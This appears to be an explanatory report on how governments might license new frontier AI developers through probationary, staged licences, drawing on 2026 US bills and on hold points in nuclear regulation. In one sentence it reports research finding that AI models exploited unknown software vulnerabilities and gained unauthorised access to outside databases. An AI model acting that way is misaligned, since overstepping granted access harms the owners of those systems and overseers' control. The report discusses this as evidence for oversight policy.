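# Probationary, staged and scope-limited licences for new frontier AI developers

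## Why a developer with no safety record is hard to license

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains, or substantially modifies, AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Since 2023, researchers, senators and at least one head of an AI company have proposed that governments license such developers, much as they license banks, airlines and nuclear plants. A probationary licence would adapt that proposal to new entrants, meaning developers of any size or funding that have no record of running frontier AI work under outside oversight. The holder would start with restricted work and earn wider permission as evidence of safe conduct accumulates. As of December 2026, no government appears to issue such a licence, so the possible designs come from proposals and from the practice of other industries.

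Suppose a new developer asks to train its first frontier model. It has money, chips and a research plan, but it has had no accidents only because it has not yet built anything that could cause one. No auditor has visited, most of the staff joined within the year, and even the founders don't know what the managers will do when a safety test fails a week before a launch. The regulator can refuse, which stops careful newcomers along with careless ones. It can approve the whole request and find out later how the developer behaves, or it can allow limited work and monitor how the developer carries it out.

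### What a licence adds

A licence is a permission that its holder must have before acting. It comes with licence conditions, which are duties the holder can be penalised for breaching, or can have the licence suspended or revoked. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contrasts licensing with ordinary enforcement, in which an authority punishes a company after it breaks a rule. The paper cites aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where governments require companies to get permission first, then report regularly and follow safety rules.

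California's disclosure law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, lets companies design their own risk management and requires them to publish an account of it, which public bodies then check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. The defence is fair where a company has practices to check, but a newcomer's safety framework describes practices it has not yet carried out.

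Liability, the duty to pay for harm, applies only after the harm has happened. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) traces support for licences to the worry that some harms from advanced AI would be too severe to deal with only afterwards. Liability also deters a start-up with no revenue less than it deters Google or Microsoft, because the start-up may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. American state bills on frontier AI put the threshold for catastrophe at around $1 billion in damage or 50 to 100 deaths, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Fines are too small to make up for the weaker deterrent. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, they are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers.

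A legislature would have to decide when a company needs a licence. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one, and give several reasons why a deployment licence alone may fall short. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Staff and paid testers use it well before the public does, and some developers may never release it, keeping it to produce inventions that they sell. Smith adds a licence for hardware, so that Microsoft, for example, would hold a licence for a data centre and OpenAI would hold others for training and release. He also describes a simpler variant, a single deployment licence with retroactive requirements on how the company trained the model. That might be enough for an established developer, but a newcomer would already have done its riskiest work so far, training the model, before anyone outside the company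 examined its practices.

A licence can cover an activity or the company itself. A Carnegie Endowment publication (2025) argues that models are a poor target for regulation because a system's abilities now depend partly on the software around the model and the computing power that runs it, and because thresholds based on training compute quickly become outdated. This favours licensing the company. The lack of a safety record does too, since safety habits belong to organisations.

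Revoking a licence also raises legal questions in the United States. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of litigation risks, finds little obstacle in substantive due process or equal protection, but argues that procedural due process requires the government to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A licence that states from the start what it covers and when it ends should make that moment easier to define, though this is untested.

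### Safety culture and the missing record

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine whether people in an organisation put safety first when doing so takes extra time or money. Nuclear experts began using the phrase after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The willingness to accept delay or expense matters most, because any AI company can produce a document that praises safety. Safety culture shows in whether an engineer reports a mistake that nobody else had noticed, what happens to the engineer afterwards, and whether a manager delays a training run over an odd test result when a competitor is about to launch.

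Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a development licence could require a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. A newcomer can set up the register in an afternoon, but it will have no entries. If it has few or none two years later, either little went wrong or staff didn't record what did. To tell which, an inspector needs to examine the company's work and logs from those two years, which a newcomer doesn't yet have.

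Documents alone should do little to change a regulator's confidence in an applicant, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the regulator is initially 70 per cent sure that an applicant is careful, and that 95 per cent of careful applicants and 85 per cent of careless ones would submit a convincing safety framework, since both can hire good consultants. By Bayes' rule, a convincing framework multiplies the odds of 70 to 30 by 95/85, which raises the regulator's confidence to only about 72 per cent. Suppose the company then operates for a year and has five near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), all of which an inspector can find in the logs. If a careful company reports each one promptly with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.5, five prompt reports multiply the odds by (0.9/0.5)<sup>5</sup>, or about 19, and raise confidence to 98 per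 cent. This somewhat overstates the value of the reports, because the calculation treats them as independent and a careless company may behave well while an inspector is watching.

The regulator wants a safety record before it grants a licence, but the applicant needs the licence to build that record. The applicant can still offer some evidence. It may have trained smaller models that needed no licence, it may employ people who ran safety work elsewhere, and it can let outsiders test whatever it already has. This evidence is useful, but developing a weak model involves few of the safety decisions that a dangerous one requires, and people who were careful at their last company may act differently under new managers and deadlines.

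The regulator also has no good statistics from the rest of the industry to use instead. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30 per cent of them.

A staged licence gets round this by letting the applicant build its record on work small enough to survive a mistake. The United States does something similar with experimental aircraft, which, as Anderljung and colleagues note, need a special certificate for testing and operate under special restrictions. For AI the licence would have five parts:

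- Hold points are stages in a project beyond which the developer may not go until the regulator releases it.
- Provisional status puts a time limit on the licence while the holder works towards a full one.
- Caps limit the computing power that the developer may use, and who may use its models and for what.
- Required staff are safety specialists whom the developer must employ as a condition of the licence.
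- Closer inspection means more frequent visits in the early years than an established developer would get.

### From the 2023 proposals to the law of December 2026

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that, according to Smith, called for licences for advanced models.

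Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious about licensing than the senators. They thought it was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and they feared it would overburden developers of 2023's systems. They asked governments to keep the requirements manageable for new entrants, with subsidies if necessary. They also acknowledged that regulation can strengthen incumbents, which is awkward because several of those making this case for licences worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

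Congress enacted none of this. CSIS describes a sharp political turn towards deregulation, in which the most demanding state bills failed and milder ones became law. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have placed duties on developers, computing providers and auditors. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both lost a requirement for outside evaluation before the governors signed them.

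Singer and colleagues have since described models that found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. This provides some of the evidence of possible harm that Anderljung and colleagues wanted. It is harder to judge whether other approaches are inadequate, because the disclosure laws have barely started.

As of December 2026, no country appears to license frontier developers, though several require filings or approve particular services. In the United States, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance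 or permitting. This limits what officials can do with the order but does not bind Congress, which had passed no federal AI law by mid-October despite competing bills, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The Center for American Progress argues that the White House already runs what amounts to a licensing regime by informally controlling releases.

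AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois statutes as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes furthest, requiring annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). Such an audit would begin to give a developer a safety record, but the developer does not need to pass an audit before training a model.

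*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a release of 18 November from the Governor of California, proposes baseline standards for all AI companies, independent verification at every stage from training to deployment, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the plan. The plan's licences are for auditors rather than developers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess developers' safety practices, and could revoke the licences of those that lost their independence or expertise. Whether a developer that failed verification would have to stop work depends on bills that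 legislators cannot introduce before 7 December.

The European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission when a model crosses the threshold for systemic risk, but the company needs no prior permission to train. GZERO Media's *China to require AI licenses* reported a proposal that every company working with generative AI should apply to the Chinese state for a licence, but the interim measures China adopted in 2023 are narrower. They require a provider whose public service could sway opinion to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm, which in practice works as an approval of the service before launch. The World Internet Conference also lists South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026), Japanese guidelines for business and a Singaporean sandbox for evaluating generative AI. None of these appears to require a developer to obtain a licence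 before it trains.

### How quickly an entrant reaches frontier scale

xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab each raised at least $1 billion when they had almost no history for a regulator to inspect, although their founders had long experience at other laboratories. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with a founding team of twelve. The company raised $6 billion in May 2024 and by that September said it had a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running in Memphis. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, had raised $1 billion by September of the same year, when it had ten employees. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, announced its plans in February 2025 with about 30 staff and raised $2 billion that July.

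Renting enough chips to train a model covered by New York's law would cost roughly $140 million, excluding salaries and failed attempts. Regulators measure the size of a training run in operations, the elementary calculations that chips perform, and the law applies above 10<sup>26</sup> of them. An H100 chip in steady use performs perhaps 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so a run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours, at a rent of $2 each. On 100,000 chips, the run takes 29 days.

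Money of this kind does not trigger New York's fuller duties. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that developers must register, publish a safety framework and regularly summarize the risks from internal use only if their revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A developer below that line must still report critical safety incidents and must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a frontier model. Safe Superintelligence announced at its founding that it would release nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. A company that kept to such a plan could train above the compute threshold for years without having to publish a transparency report under New York law.

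## Deciding which developers need a probationary licence

A law that creates probationary licences must specify which companies need one. The test must work before a company's first frontier training run, because the licence should govern that run. It must also identify developers without a safety record, whether they are large or small. The bills and drafts that circulated in Washington in 2026 do neither very well. They rely heavily on measures of size because they were meant to spare small firms.

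### What a trigger could measure

Legislators could base the decision on a developer's computing power, money, time at the frontier or the abilities of its models. Each measure leaves gaps, and one of the widest comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and change.

| Trigger | Whom it catches | Whom it misses | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Anyone who starts a very large run | Small models with strong abilities | Stay just under the line, or build on open weights |
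| Research spending | Well-funded newcomers with no sales | Developers that work cheaply | Take free computing time from an investor, or split the work between companies |
| Revenue | Companies with established products | Developers that sell nothing yet | Delay sales, or book them in another company |
| Company valuation | Start-ups that investors price highly | Non-profits and state laboratories, which have no share price | Raise loans that convert to shares later, so that nobody sets a price |
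| Measured capability | Any developer of a dangerous model, whatever the model cost | Developers whose models nobody has tested | Test less |
| Time since first frontier run | Every newcomer, including rich companies from other industries | Old developers with new owners or staff | Buy a company that has a record |

Developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take before starting it, so a compute threshold can require them to apply for a probationary licence first. But compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie paper that favours regulating companies over models, gives the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly fell below the compute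 threshold in California's SB 1047. Counting operations is also awkward, because someone must decide whether to include those wasted when a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and those used to generate artificial training data.

A capability trigger avoids the counting but takes effect late, because a newcomer that has not yet trained a model has nothing to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that it would give developers a reason not to investigate their models for dangerous abilities. Capability is more useful for deciding when a licence holder must stop and seek further permission.

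Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the decision on spending. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the last calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Because the wording includes planned spending, a regulator could apply it before a developer's first training run. They argue that company budgets change more slowly than models do, and that legislators without technical training can understand budgets. They also compare AI with finance and medicine. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. AI developers are more like banks, because they keep changing and running their systems after release.

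The time since a developer's first frontier run comes closest to measuring what the regulator wants to know, but none of the proposals described below uses it. A developer could game a test based on calendar time alone by doing one modest frontier run, waiting three years and calling itself established. The regulator could prevent this by counting only the years in which outsiders inspected the developer's work.

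### Coverage rules in the 2026 proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, starts with compute. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a frontier developer as any company that has trained one or begun to. Two higher tiers depend on money over the previous 36 months, and both parts of each test must hold:

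- A large frontier developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

Each tier adds to the duties of the one below. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a report when it deploys a new model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, undergo audits and register with the Commerce Department. Very large developers must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess whether their precautions are adequate.

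Registration is the closest thing in the bill to a licence, because a large developer may not develop a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement mostly lists names, addresses and owners, and the bill gives officials no express power to reject it. Once the law is in full operation, a developer also has 90 days to file after it first qualifies as large. A training run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 87 days on 100,000 H100 chips, so a newcomer could finish its first frontier model before it had to register.

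The June discussion draft set a much higher revenue threshold than the July bill. It covered companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*), and analysts at the law firm DLA Piper thought the draft's provisions drew on the California, New York and Illinois laws. The July bill's threshold is $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, so it reaches younger companies.

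Under the FRONTIER Act, officials may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Congress would have to act before the regulator could cover those models. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act takes a similar approach, with the same compute threshold and no financial test. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but both houses would have to approve it.

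The FRONTIER Act counts the revenue and spending of affiliates to stop companies from escaping it by splitting up. Its definition of an affiliate covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary" but does not mention direct control. Read literally, it would leave out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, which the drafters almost certainly did not intend. A spin-off that the parent funds but does not control would not count as an affiliate on any reading. A developer that moved abroad would also have to leave the American market to escape the bill, because it covers companies in American interstate or foreign commerce.

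The bill has not become law. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). In September he hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Unless the bill passes before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

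Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, proposed a different rule in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The rule would cover developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and who have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research and development budget of more than $1 billion. In October, news broke that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note published by the law firm Baker Botts on 5 November, describes the draft as early and private. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals, so the thresholds probably carry over.

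Anthropic's earlier paper, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, gave example thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The later framework multiplies the revenue figure by five and drops the capital spending threshold, which would have covered a start-up that was building a large data centre before it had done much research.

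Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, would go much further. Her National AI Charter framework would require every AI company, however small, to have a charter. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve the rest, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The plan suits newcomers badly. Safe Superintelligence would have needed the approval of Congress, which has no inspectors, when it had ten employees. Charters would come up for renewal every ten years, which is far too long for a probationary period. As of 28 November, the proposal had not been introduced as a bill and did not define "AI company".

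### Three applicants under these rules

Three invented companies show where the rules differ. Applicant A has no revenue, spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research, employs experienced people and plans a training run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Applicant B earns $600 million a year and has spent $4 billion over three years. It grew from 100 to 1,500 staff in 18 months, has few safety staff and plans a training run of 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Applicant C spends $60 million a year and uses 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> further operations to turn another company's open-weight frontier model into autonomous agents. The table assumes that each company has begun its planned work.

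| Rule | Applicant A | Applicant B | Applicant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier | Large tier | Lowest tier or nothing |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered through spending | Covered through revenue | Not covered |
| National AI Charter | Congress, almost certainly | Congress, almost certainly | New authority or Congress, depending on value |
| New York's fuller duties | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |

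At its current rate, A would spend $3.6 billion in three years, more than three times what the large tier of the FRONTIER Act requires. It stays in the lowest tier because it sells nothing, and the bill does not cover it until its training run begins. The bill leaves "gross revenues" undefined. If interest counts, a start-up with no customers and $1 billion in the bank at 4 per cent would pass $50 million in revenue after about 15 months.

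B easily meets the threshold for the large tier but not for the next one, because three years at its present revenue would bring in only $1.8 billion. An auditor would check whether B followed its own safety framework, but no IVO would assess whether the framework was adequate. B's thin safety staff and hurried hiring do not affect its tier.

C is the hardest case. Its own computing is a twentieth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but the bill counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. If the original run took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, C's version totals 2.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> and appears to be a frontier model. Whether C is a frontier developer depends on whether it "trained" that model with enough computing power. The clause on modifications refers to changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which suggests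 that the drafters were thinking of companies like C, although it could also mean a developer that updates its own model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* repeats the cumulative count but doesn't settle which developer it is attributed to.

Neither reading works well. If modifiers inherit the whole count, a student who fine-tunes a large open-weight model over a weekend may be a frontier developer. If they don't, C has no obligations, even though it builds agents from one of the strongest models available. An emergency order against the original model could extend to modified copies, but the government can issue such an order only when catastrophe looks imminent.

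### Why size thresholds let a rich newcomer through

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high threshold spares start-ups and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on the companies that matter most. Those are good reasons for using company size. Revenue is also a rough guide to whether a company can afford compliance staff and how widely people use its products. But it is a poor measure of the danger of a model still in training, and a frontier start-up spends heavily for years before it earns anything.

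Which developers a bill covers then depends heavily on whether they must meet all of its tests or only one. The FRONTIER Act requires a company to meet both a revenue test and a spending test, so a company that fails either is exempt. Anthropic's framework requires only one of the two, so it covers A. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That may be right overall, but the draft's spending test would be better for newcomers.

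Changing "and" to "or" would not turn these bills into a system of probation, because their strictest duties fall on the largest developers. Those developers have usually operated the longest, and the government already knows the most about them. Developer A, whose conduct no outsider has observed, would mainly have to file incident reports.

A regulator could require a probationary licence based on what a developer plans to do and whether it has a record of inspected work. For illustration, the rule might apply to any developer that planned to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or to add more than 10<sup>24</sup> to a frontier model, and had done less than three years of frontier work under outside inspection. All three applicants would need a licence if none had such a record. The lower threshold would exempt the student, since 10<sup>24</sup> operations cost about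 $1.4 million at $2 an hour for an H100 chip. C's modification, at about $7 million, would exceed it. The rule would still cover some small, careful companies, so the conditions for a developer like C would have to be much lighter than those for B.

The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including any approval needed before training or release that relates to catastrophic risk. If Congress passed it as written, no state, including California, could create a probationary licence, even though the federal law would not contain one. Trahan's rewrite would override only less stringent state laws, according to Lau and colleagues, so it might leave room for a state licence.

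### Fast growth and sudden jumps in capability

At least 93 per cent of B's staff joined in the past 18 months. If B had earned a good safety record before then, at most one in fifteen of its current staff would have been there at the time. New staff have to learn a company's safety habits from colleagues, and B has very few long-serving staff to teach them. An established developer's workforce could change just as quickly, and if it does, that is the case for sending the developer back to probation.

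An automatic rule would have bad side effects, however. A developer that hired several hundred safety engineers would count as fast-growing, and one that wanted to avoid the trigger could use contractors or let AI systems do more of the research. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's rewrite would require audits and disclosures where a company practises recursive self-improvement, meaning its AI systems do most of the work of developing their successors. Such a company could expand its research several times over while its headcount stayed level.

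The closest provision to a growth trigger in the FRONTIER Act is a power to order a new assessment after a substantial change in a developer's models or operations. IVOs must also report within seven days if they conclude that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds because of new model abilities or other new information. Both provisions apply only to very large developers, so B could grow its staff fifteenfold without triggering either.

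A better rule would make fast growth trigger an inspection, after which the regulator would decide whether to impose probation based on what it found. The regulator might inspect whenever more than half of the people who train and test models had joined since its last visit. B would meet that threshold. A company that grew by 30 per cent in a year would not, because new staff would make up only about 23 per cent of the total if nobody had left.

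Jumps in capability need different treatment because they happen often. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding only months after o1 came out. If every advance of that size sent its developer back to probation, few frontier developers would leave it. A jump is a reason to reassess the new model and its safeguards, but the company's record remains good evidence of how its staff behave, as long as most of them still work there.

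### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a company could argue that having to obtain a licence violates the First Amendment. If releasing a model is a form of speech, a licence requirement looks like a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens, for example by requiring official approval to publish. American courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after the speech.

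A similar objection arose in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, which *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses at length. Arms-export rules required a licence for Bernstein's encryption program, Snuffle, and he argued that this kept him from teaching and publishing his work. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that software could be speech. On Mark and Scher's reading, the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the form of a program meant for a machine rather than a human reader. The dispute ended before the Supreme Court could consider it, and the case is not binding precedent.

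Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if a court did protect model development, they expect it would uphold an approval system as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a permit scheme whose procedures protect the applicant. They think secrecy rules for AI research would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They worry more about how administrative law would affect licensing, because an agency would need a new statute from Congress and ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

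Their reply is plausible, but it depends on unsettled law and on procedures a legislature has yet to write. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film licensing, the Supreme Court required censors to decide within a short, fixed time and to go to court if they wanted to block a film. A licensing scheme that let an AI regulator leave an application unanswered for a year would be vulnerable to a similar challenge. So would one that let the regulator refuse a licence for "poor safety culture" without defining the term, since courts dislike permit schemes that give officials wide discretion over speech. Failure to report incidents would be a narrower ground for refusal and easier to prove.

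A licence requirement triggered by a planned training run or a research budget should be easier to defend than one triggered only by a developer's wish to publish, because training a model inside a data centre is further from publishing than posting its weights online.

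## How hold points work in nuclear licences

Hold points are an established tool of nuclear regulators, who let a company start building a reactor before they decide whether it may run, and keep the power to halt the project at later stages. The mechanism is easiest to follow in Britain, where the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes its guidance for inspectors.

### What a British site licence allows

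Nobody in Britain may install or operate a nuclear reactor on a site without a licence from ONR. In practice, installation starts when the builder pours the first concrete that matters to nuclear safety, so a company can clear the ground without a licence. Every licence has the same 36 standard conditions, on subjects from staff training to decommissioning.

A company can get its licence long before construction begins. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a guide for applicants, ONR must be satisfied with the site and with the company's ability to manage it safely, but the company doesn't yet need the safety report that justifies building. On paper, the licensee may then use the site to install and operate its reactor. It can't get far on the licence alone, because ONR sets hold points at key stages and releases them one at a time. They typically come before:

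- the first structural concrete or components of buildings that matter to nuclear safety
- commissioning, including the arrival of nuclear fuel
- the start of operation, such as first criticality, when the chain reaction in the core first sustains itself
- later changes to the plant that could affect safety.

ONR sees an advantage in granting the licence early, since this brings the rest of the company's preparations under supervision. It can also gather evidence about a company with no record, because the applicant spends a period "shadow working" before it gets the licence, following its planned procedures as if the licence conditions already applied. ONR then reviews how well the procedures worked. It usually expects the most shadow working from newly formed companies, although there is nothing dangerous on the site at that stage.

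Condition 21 deals with commissioning, the testing that shows whether a plant works as its designers intended. *LC21* (2021), ONR's guide for inspectors, gives the condition's full text. The licensee must divide commissioning into stages where appropriate, and ONR can require its consent before commissioning begins or moves from one stage to the next. A qualified person must control and witness the tests, and the licensee must keep full records of the results. Testing may start with no radioactive material, continue with traces of it and only then use the full amount. ONR expects the licensee to work out in advance which safety features it can't test without radioactive material, because those features will still be unproven when the later stages begin.

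### Primary and derived powers

ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) describes two legal bases for a hold point.

| | Primary powers | Derived powers |
|---|---|---|
| Where they come from | The licence conditions, under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 | The licensee's own written procedures |
| If the licensee ignores them | It commits an offence | ONR considers using its primary powers or other enforcement |
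| How a hold ends | ONR issues a formal consent | In whatever way the procedures provide, from a formal letter to an email |
| How easily they change | With difficulty | The licensee can update them after consulting ONR |

Derived powers are powers that a company gives its regulator without any statute requiring it to. The licence conditions oblige the company to write procedures for construction, commissioning and modifications, and in those procedures it can undertake to wait for ONR's agreement before certain steps. It has good reason to do so, because ONR could otherwise use its primary powers, which ONR itself calls inflexible and often unnecessary.

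The looser arrangement also lets ONR match its effort to the hazard. It can record its permission for a minor step in the minutes of a meeting, or take the safety documents for information only and let the company go ahead. But this works only if the company classifies its own work honestly. ONR warns inspectors that a company may put a change in too low a category, or split a large project into several small ones that each look harmless. A regulator has little reason to trust a newcomer's classifications, so a probationary licence should use statutory holds for its most dangerous stages and derived powers for the rest.

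### One release from start to finish

Suppose a licensee wants to begin commissioning. ONR may already know roughly when to expect the request, because good practice is for the licensee to keep a schedule of upcoming hold points, some of which the licensee may have proposed. An inspector meets the licensee's staff to learn what they plan to do, what could go wrong and what evidence they are preparing. The meeting is also the time to challenge any design choice that would be hard to reverse. But ONR tells inspectors not to hold these meetings too early or too often, because they can compromise ONR's independence and leave the licensee thinking that ONR has accepted a draft.

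The company then writes its safety case, which argues from evidence that the step is acceptably safe. Its own nuclear safety committee, or a similar body, has to consider the case before ONR formally receives it. If time is short, ONR may read a late draft to become familiar with it, but it gives no formal feedback until the final version arrives, so that the company can't use ONR's inspectors to do its internal checking.

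ONR's specialists examine the submission more closely when the activity is more hazardous, complex or new. Inspectors may also visit the site to check whether staff are ready to do what the documents describe. ONR typically plans on three months, which is not a legal limit, and expects companies to build this time into their schedules. A large or poor submission can take longer. A company refused a site licence has no statutory right of appeal, although it can ask for a review of the process or go to court. An American licence for AI developers would probably need firmer deadlines and a better right of appeal to survive the free-speech objection.

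At the end, ONR sets out the reasons for its decision in a report, an independent inspector checks it and the company gets a formal letter. For unusually contentious decisions, ONR can add a step in which the decision maker asks several colleagues whether they support the proposed decision. The colleagues normally have five working days to reply in writing and may not confer until all the replies are in, to avoid groupthink.

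### Why a regulator may stop work that is still harmless

ONR may hold construction, installation and tests without radioactive material, even though an empty reactor building can't release radiation. One reason it gives is to prevent "the foreclosure of options". Without a hold, a company may make early choices that rule out a safer plant later.

British law makes this problem worse, because a licensee can escape a safety duty by building quickly. A licensee must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means that it must make an improvement unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thicker wall would prevent £10 million of expected harm, and that a cost of more than three times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate. At the design stage, thickening the wall costs £5 million, so the licensee must do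 it. Once the thin wall is built, replacing it costs £150 million, so the licensee may leave it as it is, even though the risk is the same.

ONR says early holds also weaken what it calls "negative" or "reverse" risk arguments. It doesn't define the phrase, but a company would be making this general kind of argument if it defended its thin wall by citing the cost of replacing it.

Regulators also come under pressure to approve a plant because of the money already spent on it. That money shouldn't affect the decision on whether the plant is safe enough to run, since the company can't get it back whatever the regulator decides. But a refusal late in a project leaves lenders unpaid and customers without electricity, so they will press the regulator to find a way to approve the plant. A refusal before the first concrete is poured disappoints far fewer people.

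The pressure vessel at Flamanville 3, a French reactor, shows how installing a part before testing it can limit a regulator's options. Builders lowered the vessel, the thick steel container that holds the core, into the reactor building in January 2014. Tests later that year led to the discovery of too much carbon in parts of its lid and base, which can make steel less tough. In 2017 the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, concluded that the steel was strong enough and accepted the vessel, subject to extra inspections and a new lid. That conclusion may well have been right, but by then replacing the base would have meant removing the vessel from a building that already enclosed it. If the tests had come before installation, ASN could have assessed the steel without the prospect of such a costly removal.

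### Darlington and Flamanville 3, stage by stage

A reactor under construction at Darlington in Ontario has hold points for building work, while those at Flamanville 3 governed the start of operation.

| Reactor | Stage | Date of release |
|---|---|---|
| Darlington | Installing the foundation of the reactor building | 30 March 2026 |
| Darlington | Installing the pressure vessel | None listed |
| Darlington | Testing the plant without fuel | None listed |
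| Flamanville 3 | Commissioning, including loading fuel | 7 May 2024 |
| Flamanville 3 | First criticality | 2 September 2024 |
| Flamanville 3 | Going above 25 per cent of full power | 31 January 2025 |
| Flamanville 3 | Going above 80 per cent of full power | 12 December 2025 |

In April 2025 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) licensed Ontario Power Generation (OPG) to build one BWRX-300, a small reactor of a new design. CNSC's *Decision by the Commission to authorize Ontario Power Generation Inc. to construct* (2025) lists the three hold points and authorises a senior official to release them. OPG needs another licence to run the reactor. It applied for that licence in March 2026, and the Commission will decide after a public hearing.

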